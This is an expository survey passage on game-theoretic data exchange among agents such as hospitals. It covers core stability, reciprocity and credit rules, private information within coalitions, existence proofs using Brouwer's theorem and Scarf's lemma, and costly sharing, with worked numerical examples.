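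An exchange with a cycle can also be core-stable, for example when the withheld data is useless to the recipients. If a retailer and a hospital have no use for each other's data and share nothing, there is an arrow in each direction, but neither could gain from sharing.

A coalition may also gain nothing by leaving because it loses outsiders' data. Suppose C gives all its data to A and B, who both give all of theirs to C but nothing to each other. A, B and C get utilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. The arrows between A and B form a cycle, but if A and B leave and share with each other, they lose C's data and still get 1/2 each. C already has all the data, so it would not join a deviation either, and the exchange is core-stable. Akrami and colleagues remark that the members of a cycle can improve their utilities by sharing among themselves, but A and B cannot here.

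A and B could gain if they could add a swap to what they already have. *Complexity of Stability in Trading Networks* (2018) studies a notion of stability in which a group of firms can make new contracts with each other while keeping any of their existing ones. If data exchange worked that way and every agent always valued more data, an exchange would be stable exactly when it had no cycle of agents who could each pass more data to the next. The agents in such a cycle would all gain by doing so. Without a cycle, every group has a member who already receives everything the rest of the group owns, so that member cannot gain from a new contract within the group.

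### Losing access

Whether a coalition that leaves loses outsiders' data depends partly on when it leaves. If the agents are still deciding which exchange to carry out, nobody has received any data yet, so it is right to set outsiders' data to zero. Once an exchange is under way, setting it to zero is right only if the outsiders can withdraw access.

ELIXIR Luxembourg, a platform that hosts research datasets, gives users access for the period specified in a data use agreement. Access ends automatically when the agreement expires unless a committee has already approved an extension. A hospital that left a group run on these terms would lose access to the others' data when its agreements ran out.

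A coalition that leaves may keep copies of data it has already received. In dataset markets, according to *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a "sale" is usually a licence that may limit how long the buyer can use the data and forbid passing it on. The main threat to sellers is leakage through copying, internal sharing or misuse, and a licence helps only if someone enforces it. A trained model has some of the same effect as a copy. If a server sends hospital A only a model improved with B's data, A never sees B's records but keeps the improved model after it leaves. A then loses only later improvements. That loss might be serious for a model of road delays, which needs fresh data, but minor for a task that rarely changes.

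If leavers keep the data they have received, the test changes only in its second step, which now keeps outsiders' data at its present level. An agent still never gains less in a larger group, because each new member's contribution rises from its present level to all of its data, so the removal procedure still works. In the example where A and B each have C's data but not each other's, they can now leave together and reach 2/3 each, so ε* rises from 0 to 1/6.

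Exchanges without cycles remain stable in this case. The member with no arrow pointing to it already has everything the other members own and keeps the rest of its data, so it gains nothing by leaving. But these exchanges may not be stable if leavers can also pass on other agents' data. Suppose A gives its data only to C, B gives its data only to A, and C gives its data to both A and B. The only arrows are from A to B and from B to C, so there is no cycle. B and C each receive 1 unit and have a utility of 1/2. If C can pass A's data to B in return for B's own data, both utilities rise to 2/3. Akrami and colleagues note that sharing gradients instead of records prevents this.

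### Data that nobody has examined

Calculating u_i(S) requires knowing how useful a bundle would be to an agent that has never received it. The trusted server that runs the exchange can measure this, but the members of a possible coalition may have no such server. Some of the coalitions that the test identifies may therefore never realise that they could gain by leaving.

If every estimated utility is within δ of its true value, every estimated gain is within 2δ of its true value, and so is the estimate of ε*. If the agents know their present utilities exactly, the error in ε* is at most δ. Suppose the hospitals estimate the value of untried bundles to within 0.02. When A and B swap and C takes no part, their estimate of ε* will be between 0.147 and 0.187, so they can be sure that some coalition can gain. For an exchange with a true ε* of 0.011, they could not tell whether any coalition can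 gain.

Getting an estimate to within 0.02 is harder. Buyers struggle to judge a provider's data before signing a contract (*Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, 2026), and most valuation methods assume direct access to the data (*Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, 2025). But an owner who shows the data to prove its worth may give away what it was trying to trade. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general difficulty as a commitment problem, because the other party cannot credibly promise to use what it has seen only for their mutual benefit, and confidentiality agreements require costly monitoring and litigation.

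Cryptography can let two hospitals calculate how much they would gain from combining their data without either seeing the other's records. But the result itself can leak information, according to *Should We Combine Our Data?* (2026). *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) explains that this leak is hard to avoid because a valuation is designed to detect how much a record changes a model, which may reveal that the record is in the dataset or that it is unusual. Adding random noise hides this information but often makes the valuations useless, especially for identifying the most influential records. Methods that instead measure only how similar two datasets are do not establish that a single model would fit both.

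The no-cycle condition avoids these problems because it depends only on the table of fractions. As long as extra data never makes anyone worse off, one can use the condition to show that an exchange is core-stable without knowing how much anyone values any dataset.

### Private information inside a coalition

The owner of a dataset often knows more about its quality than anyone else, so what a coalition can gain depends on how much its members tell each other. *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (Wilson, 1978) proposed two versions of the core for economies where people have private information. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) defines both versions in terms of events, which are sets of possible states of the world.

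In the coarse core, a coalition can object to an allocation only if some event is common knowledge among its members and each member expects to gain given what it privately knows. Common knowledge means that all the members know the event has occurred, all know the others know, and so on. In the fine core, members can share their private information, so a coalition can object if all its members expect to gain once they know that some event has occurred. The fine core is smaller because it allows more objections.

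Suppose A and B swap data and leave C out, as before, but C's data is equally likely to be worthless or as good as theirs, and only C knows which. A and B each gain 1/6 by letting C in if its data is good, and nothing if it is worthless. Under the coarse rule, the three can't communicate, so A and B each expect to gain 1/12 and the exchange is stable for ε of 1/12 or more. Under the fine rule, C might be able to show that its data is good, so the exchange is stable only for ε of 1/6 or more.

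Requiring common knowledge prevents agents from ignoring what they could learn from each other's consent. *The Core of Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Lee and Volij, 1997) illustrates this with two people who each have an envelope of money. The first and second person's amounts are equally likely to be 1 and 2, 4 and 2, 4 and 8, or 16 and 8, and each person sees only their own. Suppose the first has 4 and the second has 8. The first thinks the other envelope contains 2 or 8, for an average of 5, and the second thinks it contains 4 or 16, for an average of 10, so both would like to swap. But if the first person had 16, they would know that the other had 8 and would refuse. The second person should therefore infer from the first's willingness to swap that the first has 4.

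Agreeing to exchange data reveals less about the data's quality than agreeing to swap envelopes reveals about their contents, because a hospital that shares its dataset still has it, while a person who swaps envelopes gives up their own. If sharing is free, a hospital with excellent data has as much reason to agree as one with poor data. This changes if sharing is costly or helps a competitor.

The fine core can be empty, even in a simple economy. Lee and Volij give the numbers for an example by Wilson, which has three agents, one good and three equally likely states. Each agent's utility is the logarithm of the amount it gets.

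| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 owns | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 owns | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 3 owns | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The agent who owns 5 units knows the state. The other two know only that it is one of two states, and each of them owns 1 unit in one state and 3 in the other. They can insure themselves by sharing their 4 units equally, which raises each one's expected utility from 0.549 to 0.693. The agent with 5 units is no better off, but the other two can each give it 0.05 units and still gain, so all three prefer this to no trade.

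The arrangement breaks down if agents can communicate. In state a, agents 1 and 2 own 8 units between them but receive only about 7. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that the state is a, they can leave together and take, for example, 5.5 and 2.5. The agents with 5 and 3 units can do the same in the other two states.

No other allocation avoids this problem. To prevent the objection, the agents who own 5 and 3 must get at least 8 together, which leaves at most 1 for the remaining agent. The agents who own 5 and 1 must get at least 6 together, which leaves at most 3 for the agent who owns 3. So an uninformed agent never gets more than it owns, and it won't accept less on average. The only allocation left is no trade, but all three agents prefer the insurance to no trade, so the fine core is empty. The coarse core contains the insurance, because agents 1 and 2 cannot use what only agent 1 knows. Wilson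 concluded that restricting communication preserves opportunities for insurance, and proved that the coarse core is non-empty in general.

Data exchange with free sharing does not have this problem. In the full exchange, every agent has all the data in every state, so nothing the members of a coalition tell each other can give them a reason to leave. The full exchange is therefore in the fine core if worthless data does no harm. The same is true of every exchange without cycles, because every coalition has a member who already receives all the data the other members own, whether good or bad.

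For other exchanges, it can matter whether we use the coarse or the fine rule, and the right choice may depend on what the agents can verify. In *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, Serrano and Vohra (2005) model a coalition that votes on whether to replace the existing allocation and does so only if every member agrees. If the members' private information eventually becomes public and contracts can depend on it, the allocations that survive all such votes form the fine core. If nobody can ever check that information, members might lie, and the surviving allocations instead form the credible core proposed by Dutta and Vohra. Forges and Serrano report that even the coarse core can be empty when members must have no incentive to lie.

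The quality of a dataset is at least partly verifiable. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* proposes an auction in which sellers state the quality of their data, and the buyer checks the winner's claim against the data the winner delivers. A hospital's benefit from the data it receives may be harder to verify, because it depends on a task that the hospital itself describes.

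## Stability combined with reciprocity

Core stability allows one-sided exchanges, like the one in which hospital C gives away all its data for nothing. The core assumes that C will accept this because it has no better alternative, but in practice C may refuse to share anything. Reciprocity rules out such exchanges by requiring each agent to receive as much utility as it contributes to others.

### Why agents want a return

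In *A systematic review of barriers to data sharing in public health*, van Panhuis, Paul and colleagues (2014) identified 20 barriers in 65 documents. One was a lack of reciprocity. People who produced data often felt exploited, because others analysed it quickly and took the publications and career advancement. Only five documents described this barrier, and only two of those contained original data.

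Later interview studies also found that reciprocity matters in decisions to share data. Devriendt, Borry and Shabani (2021), in *Factors that influence data sharing through data sharing platforms*, interviewed 17 people who ran long-term health studies or built platforms for sharing their data, and found that reciprocity was one of six core values behind their decisions. *Data reuse in global health* found that data providers in low- and middle-income countries had become cautious about requests, partly because earlier sharing had brought them nothing. In interviews for *Individual notions of fair data sharing from the perspectives of Swiss stakeholders*, some participants shared data mainly because they expected to receive data back. ZEW's *Data Sharing*, which reports a survey of 1,400 German firms, lists reciprocal sharing, payment and legal certainty among the things that could encourage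 firms to share more.

This is good evidence that one-sided sharing discourages people. It is weaker evidence for the exact condition economists use, because many of the researchers wanted something other than data. Most of the researchers Devriendt and colleagues interviewed wanted to take part in the analysis, and several would share only if they could.

### Credit and surplus

To compare what agents give with what they get, one needs a rule for dividing each agent's utility among the agents whose data produced it. Let c_ij(x) be the credit that agent i earns for the data it gives agent j in exchange x. Akrami and colleagues require three properties:

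- Monotonicity: c_ij never falls when agent i gives agent j more data.
- Normalisation: c_ij is 0 if agent i gives agent j nothing.
- Efficiency: the credits that other agents earn for the data they give agent j add up to agent j's utility, so Σ_i c_ij = u_j.

The Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, as does a proportional rule, which divides the utility according to how much data each agent gave. But some rules that are hardly fair also satisfy them, so the fairness of a reciprocal exchange depends on the rule it uses. Suppose two hospitals each give one unit of equally good data to a third, which uses it to estimate an average and gets a utility of 2/3. The Shapley value credits each donor with 1/3. A rule that always counts hospital 1's data first also satisfies the three conditions, but it credits hospital 1 with 1/2 and hospital 2 with 1/6.

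An agent's surplus is the credit it earns minus the utility it receives:

Δ_i(x) = Σ_j c_ij(x) − u_i(x).

An exchange is reciprocal if every surplus is 0, and δ-reciprocal if every surplus is between −δ and δ. By efficiency, each unit of utility an agent receives is a unit of credit for somebody, so the surpluses always add up to 0. An exchange is therefore reciprocal if nobody gives more than they get.

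In the following example, three agents value each other's datasets. An agent's values for different datasets add up, half a dataset is worth half as much as the whole, and each agent's credit for sharing data equals the value of that data to the recipient.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's data | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B's data | 1 | – | 0.1 |
| C's data | 0.5 | 0 | – |

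If nobody shares anything, every surplus is 0, so the exchange is reciprocal. But it is not core-stable, because A and B could both gain by swapping. The full exchange is core-stable, but it is not reciprocal:

| Full exchange | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Credit | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Surplus | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

B gives far more than it gets, and A gets far more than it gives. If B gives A a tenth of the dataset instead of all of it, A's utility falls to 0.6 and B's credit falls to 0.2, so every surplus becomes 0. The exchange is still core-stable, because B and C already have the highest utility they can get and A cannot gain by acting alone.

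This is usually harder, because when datasets overlap, each agent's credit also depends on what others give. If hospital 1 is the only donor to a hospital estimating an average, it earns a credit of 1/2. If hospital 2 then gives the same amount, hospital 1's Shapley credit falls to 1/3, although hospital 1 gives as much as before. Hospital 1 must then give more elsewhere or receive less, which changes other agents' credits in turn. Akrami and colleagues point out that, for this reason, an obvious method fails: start with a reciprocal exchange, let a blocking coalition improve it, restore reciprocity and repeat. It may be impossible to restore reciprocity for the agents outside the coalition.

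### A reciprocal and core-stable exchange always exists

Akrami and colleagues proved that an exchange with both properties always exists if the utility and credit functions are continuous, more data never lowers utility, and the credit rule meets the three conditions. Utilities do not have to be concave, and datasets can overlap or complement each other.

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. The theorem cannot be applied directly to a function that moves data around in core-stable exchanges until they are reciprocal, because the set of core-stable exchanges is not convex. For example, when only A and B exchange data, an exchange is core-stable exactly when at least one of them gives everything. It is therefore core-stable for A to give everything and get nothing, or for B to do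 so, but the average of these two exchanges, in which each gives half, is not core-stable.

The proof starts from the no-cycle test for ε-core-stability, in which losing a fraction α of one dataset lowers an agent's utility by at most ε/n. Akrami and colleagues restrict attention to exchanges in which the product of the withheld fractions 1 − x_ij along every possible cycle of agents is at most α^n. A cycle contains at most n agents, so at least one of its fractions must be α or less. The test does not count a fraction that small as withholding, so no cycle remains and the exchange is ε-core-stable.

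**Making it convex.** This set is still not convex, but a change of variables makes it so. Let

z_ij = log(1/(1 − x_ij)).

Sharing nothing corresponds to z = 0, sharing half the data to 0.69, sharing 90% to 2.30 and sharing 99% to 4.61. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the z values along each cycle must now sum to at least n log(1/α). These linear inequalities, together with an upper limit M on each z_ij, define a closed, bounded, convex set Z.

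With two agents and α = 0.1, the two values of z must add up to at least 4.61. This holds when either agent shares 99% and the other shares nothing. If we average the fractions shared in these two exchanges, each agent shares 49.5%, which violates the condition. If we average the values of z instead, each agent has z = 2.30 and shares 90%, which satisfies it.

The next step defines a function from Z to itself that moves the data exchange towards balance. For every ordered pair of agents i and j, the function lowers z_ij if i has the larger surplus, because i then gives too much relative to j, and raises z_ij if i has the smaller surplus. The size of the step is the distance to the edge of Z in that direction, multiplied by the difference in surpluses and by a constant small enough to keep the step inside Z. The function then averages the results over all pairs.

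Convexity ensures that the average is still in Z. It also makes the distance to the edge concave in the starting point, which Akrami and colleagues use to show that the function is continuous. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point z*. Only the step for the pair (i, j) affects z_ij, so none of the individual steps can move z* either.

To see why z* is reciprocal, suppose it is not, and let S be the set of agents with positive surpluses. Together they earn more credit from outsiders than outsiders earn from them. So some agent i in S gives useful data to some agent j outside S, and i has a larger surplus than j. The function would therefore lower z_ij, unless z* is on the boundary of Z.

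If it is, there is a cycle through i and j whose values add up to exactly n log(1/α). The surplus is lower at j than at i, so on the way from j back to i along this cycle it must rise from some agent a to the next agent b. The function would then raise z_ab, which is possible because raising a value never breaks a cycle condition and M is larger than the total for the whole cycle. Either way the function would move z*, a contradiction. The exchange is therefore reciprocal, and it is ε-core-stable because it comes from Z.

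The change of variables works only for positive α, because log(1/α) grows without limit as α approaches 0. Akrami and colleagues therefore take a limit of reciprocal exchanges as ε approaches 0, which preserves reciprocity and turns approximate stability into exact stability.

The proof does not provide an efficient way to find the exchange, although the same authors give a local search algorithm for data with diminishing returns.

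### Balance on average

Bhaskara and colleagues independently proved a similar result for whole datasets and random exchanges. For each agent i and each set S of other agents, they choose a probability x_iS that agent i receives the data of exactly the agents in S. Each agent's expected utility must equal its expected credit.

Without randomness, the only such exchange may be one in which nothing is shared. For example, if A and B can only share whole datasets, and A gets a utility of 1 and B gets 0.2 when both share, the only balanced outcome is no exchange. With randomness, B can always receive A's data while A receives B's data with probability 0.2, so each expects a utility of 0.2. A receives nothing in about four rounds out of five, but its average utility approaches 0.2 over repeated trades.

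Balance alone is fairly easy to achieve. Suppose each agent receives either everybody's data or nothing. Bhaskara and colleagues show that finding balanced probabilities is then the same as finding the steady state of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at random. In the example with A, B and C, B gets all the data every time, while A and C each get all of it with probability 2/11. The expected utilities of A, B and C are about 0.27, 0.2 and 0.09. This exchange is not stable, because A and C could leave and get 0.4 each in a balanced exchange with each other.

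To prove that some balanced exchange is ε-core-stable, Bhaskara and colleagues use Scarf's lemma, the combinatorial result behind Scarf's theorem on balanced games. They round utilities to multiples of ε/2, which leaves finitely many outcomes to consider, and list the outcomes that each coalition could achieve through a balanced exchange. The lemma assigns weights to these outcomes so that no agent's weights add up to more than 1. It also ensures that, for every outcome on the list, some agent in the coalition has weights that add up to exactly 1, all on outcomes at least as good for that agent. That agent therefore has no reason to join the coalition in deviating to the listed outcome.

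If we read the weights as probabilities, each agent takes part in one coalition's exchange some of the time and another's the rest of the time. The combined exchange is balanced because each of its parts is. This method therefore cannot rule out unbalanced deviations, because including them in the list might make the combined exchange unbalanced too.

Their result is approximate, but the same limiting argument makes it exact, because a random exchange is a finite list of probabilities and expected utility is continuous in them.

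### Whether a departing coalition has to be fair

Bhaskara and colleagues consider only balanced deviations, while Akrami and colleagues let a departing coalition exchange data however it likes. The following exchange among A, B and C is stable under only one of these definitions. A gives half its data to B and all of it to C. B gives all its data to C and nothing to A. C gives all its data to A.

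| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility if A and B leave and share everything | 1 | 0.2 | – |
| Best utility if A and B leave and must be reciprocal | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

The exchange is reciprocal, but A and B can each double their utility by leaving and sharing all their data with each other. They could not do this reciprocally, because A's data is worth at most 0.2 to B, so A could receive at most 0.2 in return. No other coalition can block the exchange, because C already has all the data and neither A nor B can gain alone. The exchange is therefore core-stable if departing coalitions must be reciprocal, but not otherwise.

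An exchange can be stable under the weaker definition even when another would make some participants better off and none worse off. In the exchange found earlier, where B gives A a tenth of its data, A gets 0.6, B gets 0.2 and C still gets 0.5. That exchange is also reciprocal, and both A and B gain from it. But C does not gain, and A and B cannot make the change without C, so no coalition blocks the original exchange under the weaker definition.

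If deviations are unrestricted, every reciprocal and core-stable exchange must give B all of A's data. A's data is worth at most 0.6 to the others, so a reciprocal exchange can never give A the 1 it would get by leaving with B. Since A would always gain by leaving with B, the exchange is stable only if B has nothing to gain from leaving with A.

Which definition is better depends on why the exchange is reciprocal. If a platform imposes the rule, a coalition that leaves the platform is no longer bound by the rule. B would willingly double its utility, even though A gains much more. If the agents themselves object to giving more than they get, as many of the researchers in the interviews did, B might refuse. But then B's utility function is incomplete, because it depends only on the data B receives.

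If it is unclear whether deviations must be reciprocal, it is safer to assume they are unrestricted, because any exchange that survives unrestricted deviations also survives reciprocal ones. Akrami and colleagues' theorem shows that such an exchange still exists.

### What reciprocity costs

Agents lose nothing by sharing copies of their data, so withholding data to achieve reciprocity wastes utility. The full exchange gives A, B and C a total utility of 2.2, while no reciprocal exchange gives them more than 1.3. An agent whose data is useless to everyone else gets nothing in a reciprocal exchange, even though the others would lose nothing by helping it.

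Requiring stability as well can make the loss much larger. Bhaskara and colleagues construct an example in which every core-stable exchange has a total utility smaller than that of the best reciprocal exchange by a factor of order √n. In the version with 103 agents, each agent from 1 to 102 wants the next agent's dataset, which contains one unit. Agents 1 and 103 also want each other's data, and each has 100 units for the other. An agent's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, and donors earn credit in proportion to the amount they give.

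One reciprocal exchange gives each of the first 102 agents the next agent's data, and gives agent 103 the data of agent 1 with probability 1/10. Everyone gets a utility of 1 and earns a credit of 1. But agents 1 and 103 could leave and swap data, getting a utility of 10 each, so a core-stable exchange must give them at least that.

Agent 1 must then almost always receive agent 103's 100 units. Adding agent 2's single unit raises agent 1's utility only from 10 to 10.05, and agent 2 gets about a hundredth of the credit, or 0.1. Reciprocity then limits agent 2's utility to about 0.1. Agent 3 gets credit only from agent 2's utility, so agent 3 also gets about 0.1, and so on down the line.

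| Requirement | Highest total utility for 103 agents |
|---|---|
| Core-stable only | 121 (the full exchange) |
| Reciprocal only | at least 103 |
| Both | about 31 |

Requiring both stability and reciprocity is harmful because agents 1 and 103 can insist on a trade that makes agent 2's data almost worthless, and everyone else depends on the credit agent 2 earns. Either requirement alone does little damage.

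The credit rule also contributes to the gap. Under the Shapley value, agent 2 would earn about 0.52 when agent 1 receives both datasets, because agent 2's unit is counted first in half of the orderings. The highest total in a core-stable reciprocal exchange would then be about 73. Bhaskara and colleagues leave open whether some other example has a gap of order √n under the Shapley value.

As a compromise, they suggest choosing at random between an exchange with high total utility, with probability λ, and a core-stable one, with probability 1 − λ. The mixture is balanced on average. Its total utility is at least λ times that of the first exchange, and every agent gets at least 1 − λ times its utility in the core-stable exchange. No coalition can therefore multiply every member's utility by more than 1/(1 − λ) by leaving. With λ = 1/2, the 103 agents would get a total utility of about 67. Agents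 1 and 103 would get 5.5 each, and could raise this to 10 by leaving.

Bhaskara and colleagues also consider unbalanced exchanges, in which the platform pays agents who give more than they get and charges those who get more than they give, up to fixed limits. This can raise total utility considerably, but it does not help institutions that cannot buy or sell data.

### Swapping equal amounts

So far, the agents already have their data, and the only reason to withhold it is fairness. If they still have to collect it, reciprocity also gives them a reason to do so. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, study agents who draw samples from a common source at a cost per sample. Under their contract, each pair of agents swaps equal numbers of samples, as many as the one with fewer can match. If agent i collects x_i samples, it ends up with

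t_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} min(x_i, x_j).

Suppose three agents each pay 1 per sample and get a benefit of 20√t from t samples. An agent working alone would collect 100 samples. If the agents agree to share everything, nobody has a reason to collect more once the group has 100 in total, because another sample would cost its collector 1 and add less than 1 to its benefit. Under the equal-swap contract, each extra sample an agent collects brings it two more from the others, as long as they have collected at least as many.

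| Arrangement | Collected by each | Available to each | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full sharing, equal effort | 33 | 100 | 167 |
| Equal swaps | 300 | 900 | 300 |

The contract does not guarantee the outcome in the last row. Any common amount from 33 to 300 is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by collecting samples that the others will not match. Hakim and colleagues prove that there is always a largest equilibrium, in which every agent has at least as much data as in any other equilibrium and is at least as well off. Their algorithm finds it by identifying the agent who would stop collecting first even if everyone else matched its samples, fixing that agent's amount, and repeating the process with the rest.

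If the third agent's cost rises to 2 per sample, it collects only 75 samples. The other two then collect 162.5 each, and their utilities fall from 300 to 237.5. The third agent's utility is 150. Each of the other two withholds 87.5 samples from the third agent, although copying them would be free. If they shared these samples, the third agent would have less reason to collect its own.

Hakim and colleagues prove that, under the contract, no other collection amounts would make one agent better off without making another worse off. But all three agents could do better under a different contract, in which they share everything. If the first two collected 240 samples each and the third collected 145, their utilities would be 260, 260 and 210. The coalition of all three can therefore block the equal-swap outcome if its members can commit to these amounts. Without that commitment, each would do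 better to collect less. Equal swaps need no such commitment, because an agent who collects less also receives less.

The platform must know the agents' costs and benefits to calculate the largest equilibrium. Bhaskara and colleagues found that, in their model, no rule can both remove the incentive to hide data or tasks and come close to the highest total utility. Hakim and colleagues, however, found that agents have no incentive to misreport their costs and benefits if the platform can refuse data to anyone who collects less than it recommends and ignores any data submitted beyond that amount.

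Without enforcement, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose samples cost 1 each, agent 1 needs 10 samples for a benefit of 100, and agent 2 needs 8 for a benefit of 20. If both are honest, the platform recommends that agent 1 collect 6 and agent 2 collect 4, and agent 1's utility is 94. If agent 1 claims to have no use for data, the platform recommends that agent 2 collect 8. Agent 1 can then collect 5 samples and swap them for 5 of agent 2's, which raises its utility to 95.

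Akrami and Chaudhury note that this kind of reciprocity concerns quantities of data, not utility. If A, B and C had datasets of equal size, for example, the full exchange would satisfy the equal-swap contract, even though B gives A five times as much utility as it gets back. Counting samples makes more sense in the setting that Hakim and colleagues study, where all samples come from the same source and are interchangeable. They leave open how to extend the contract to agents who collect different types of data or whose samples overlap.

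## Stability when sharing data is costly

The previous sections mostly treated sharing data as free. In practice, a hospital has to clean its records and remove patients' names, the patients may lose some privacy, and a company may lose an advantage over its rivals. Song and colleagues include such costs in agent i's utility:

u_i(x) = p_i(data i receives) − c_i(data i shares).

The payoff p_i depends on column i of the exchange table, and the cost c_i depends on row i. Both are 0 if agent i exchanges nothing, and neither decreases as the amount of data grows. When sharing is costly, a coalition that leaves loses outsiders' data but saves the cost of sharing with them.

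The full exchange may therefore be unstable. In the example of the three hospitals that estimate an average, each has one unit of data and gets a payoff of 1 − 1/(1 + D) from receiving D units. Sharing a whole dataset with one other hospital costs 0.2, and sharing part of it costs proportionately less.

| Exchange | Units each receives | Payoff | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share everything | 2 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
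| Two swap everything, without the third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All three share 62% with each other | 1.24 | 0.553 | 0.247 | 0.306 |

Any two hospitals would leave the full exchange to share only with each other, because a second partner's data adds 0.167 to a hospital's payoff and sharing with that partner costs 0.2. The exchange is core-stable if each hospital shares 62% of its data with each of the others. Each unit of data received costs its sender 0.2, so a hospital that receives D units adds 1 − 1/(1 + D) − 0.2D to its coalition's total utility. This is at most 0.306, which is each hospital's utility when all share 62%, so no coalition can give all its members more.

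### Three agents who cannot settle

With other payoffs and costs, there may be no core-stable exchange. In an example by Song and colleagues, sharing costs limit each of three agents to sharing with only one other. The following values produce the utilities in their example.

| Dataset shared | Worth to the recipient | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
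| 2 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

A dataset is worth nothing until the recipient has, say, 99% of it, and its value then rises to the full amount over the last 1%. An agent that shares fractions a and b of its data with the other two agents has an extra cost of 100ab. Sharing 99% with both would add a cost of about 98, far more than any possible payoff.

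So sharing less than 99% brings no benefit, sharing with two agents causes a large loss, and no agent will share without getting something in return. Only six exchanges remain, and each has a blocking coalition.

| Exchange | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Blocked by | Their new utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.25, 0.125 |
| 1 and 2 swap | 0.25, 0.125, 0 | 2 and 3 | 0.25, 0.125 |
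| 2 and 3 swap | 0, 0.25, 0.125 | 3 and 1 | 0.25, 0.125 |
| 3 and 1 swap | 0.125, 0, 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.25, 0.125 |
| 1 gives to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 0.5, 0.125, −0.125 | 3 alone | 0 |
| 1 gives to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | −0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 1 alone | 0 |

Agent 1 prefers swapping with 2 to swapping with 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2. Every pair therefore includes someone who would rather swap with the agent left out, who would accept any partner.

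Ignoring small gains does not make any exchange stable, because every member of a blocking coalition gains at least about 0.125, half of what the better-off member of a pair earns. If ε is much below 0.125, no exchange is ε-core-stable. At about 0.125, all six exchanges become stable.

### Averaging the coalitions' exchanges

Song and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists if all payoff functions are concave and all cost functions are convex. Roughly, these conditions mean that half of the data gives at least half of the payoff, and sharing half as much data costs at most half as much.

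They use the averaging argument for ordinary goods to show that the game is balanced, which is enough by Scarf's theorem. Suppose that each coalition S in a balanced collection with weights w_S has an exchange x^S that gives each member i a utility of at least u_i. Now let all the agents share the weighted averages of these amounts:

x_ij = Σ_{S∋i,j} w_S x_ij^S.

The weights of the coalitions containing agent i add up to 1, so x_ij is never more than 1 and the exchange is feasible. With ordinary goods, the averages also had to add up to the total endowment, but data exchange doesn't require this.

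In the new exchange, agent i receives and shares the average of what it received and shared in its coalitions. Because p_i is concave, its payoff is at least the average of its payoffs in those coalitions, and because c_i is convex, its cost is at most the average of its costs. Its utility is therefore at least u_i.

In the hospital example, each of the three pairs can give both its members a utility of 0.3. If each pair's exchange has a weight of 1/2, the average exchange has every hospital share half its data with each of the other two. Each hospital still receives one unit of data, and sharing still reduces its utility by 0.2, leaving it with 0.3, the same as in a pair.

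Scarf's theorem also requires that if a coalition can achieve some list of utilities, it can achieve any list of lower non-negative utilities. This needs a proof because giving agent j less data lowers j's utility but also saves the giver some cost, so the giver's utility rises and may exceed its target. Song and colleagues keep cutting the data given to whoever is above target, and show that after finitely many cuts everyone is as close to the target as required.

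The theorem still holds if some data lowers the payoff, as long as the payoff function is concave. Song and colleagues leave open whether one can find exchanges that are both reciprocal and core-stable when sharing is costly.

### When one condition fails

The averaging argument fails in the three-agent example. If each agent shares half its data with each of the others, nobody gets a useful amount, and the extra cost is 100 × ½ × ½ = 25. The example's payoffs are not concave and its costs are not convex. Song and colleagues also construct two versions that each violate only one of these conditions, concavity or convexity, and neither version has a core-stable exchange.

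In one version, payoffs are linear, so half a dataset is worth exactly half as much as the whole. But the cost of sharing with one partner reaches its maximum after a small fraction of the data and then stays constant. An agent that shares more than this fraction might as well share everything, since doing so adds no cost, so only the six exchanges above remain to consider. Averaging them fails because every agent would then share with two partners, and sharing more than a small fraction with both is extremely costly.

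The other version keeps the all-or-nothing payoffs but makes costs convex. An agent's costs are proportional to the amount it shares, up to the equivalent of one whole dataset, and rise steeply beyond that. A legal limit on total disclosure might have this effect. The average exchange stays within the limit and costs no more than the pairs' swaps did, but it gives agents half-datasets, which are worthless to them.

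When payoffs are nearly concave and costs nearly convex, an approximately core-stable exchange still exists. Suppose costs are convex and each payoff function lies on or below some concave function, by at most δ. If we replace the payoffs with these concave functions, the theorem gives a core-stable exchange. In any deviation from it, some member gains nothing under the concave payoffs, and so gains at most δ under the true ones. The exchange is therefore δ-core-stable. If costs are not convex but lie on or above some convex function, by at most γ, replacing them in the same way gives a (δ + γ)-core-stable exchange. This guarantee is useful when δ and γ are small, but in the three-agent example δ is larger than any utility the agents could get.

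### How payoffs grow with data

Whether payoffs are concave depends on how a model learns. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes a learner that meets situations at random and succeeds in those it has mastered. If it masters each situation the first time it meets it and forgets nothing, its success rate after t examples is 1 − Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^t, where p_k is the probability of situation k. Each example then adds less than the one before, whatever the probabilities. With 100 equally likely situations, the first 100 examples bring the success rate to 63%, and the next 100 add only 23 percentage points. The curve becomes S-shaped if the learner masters new situations more easily the more it already knows.

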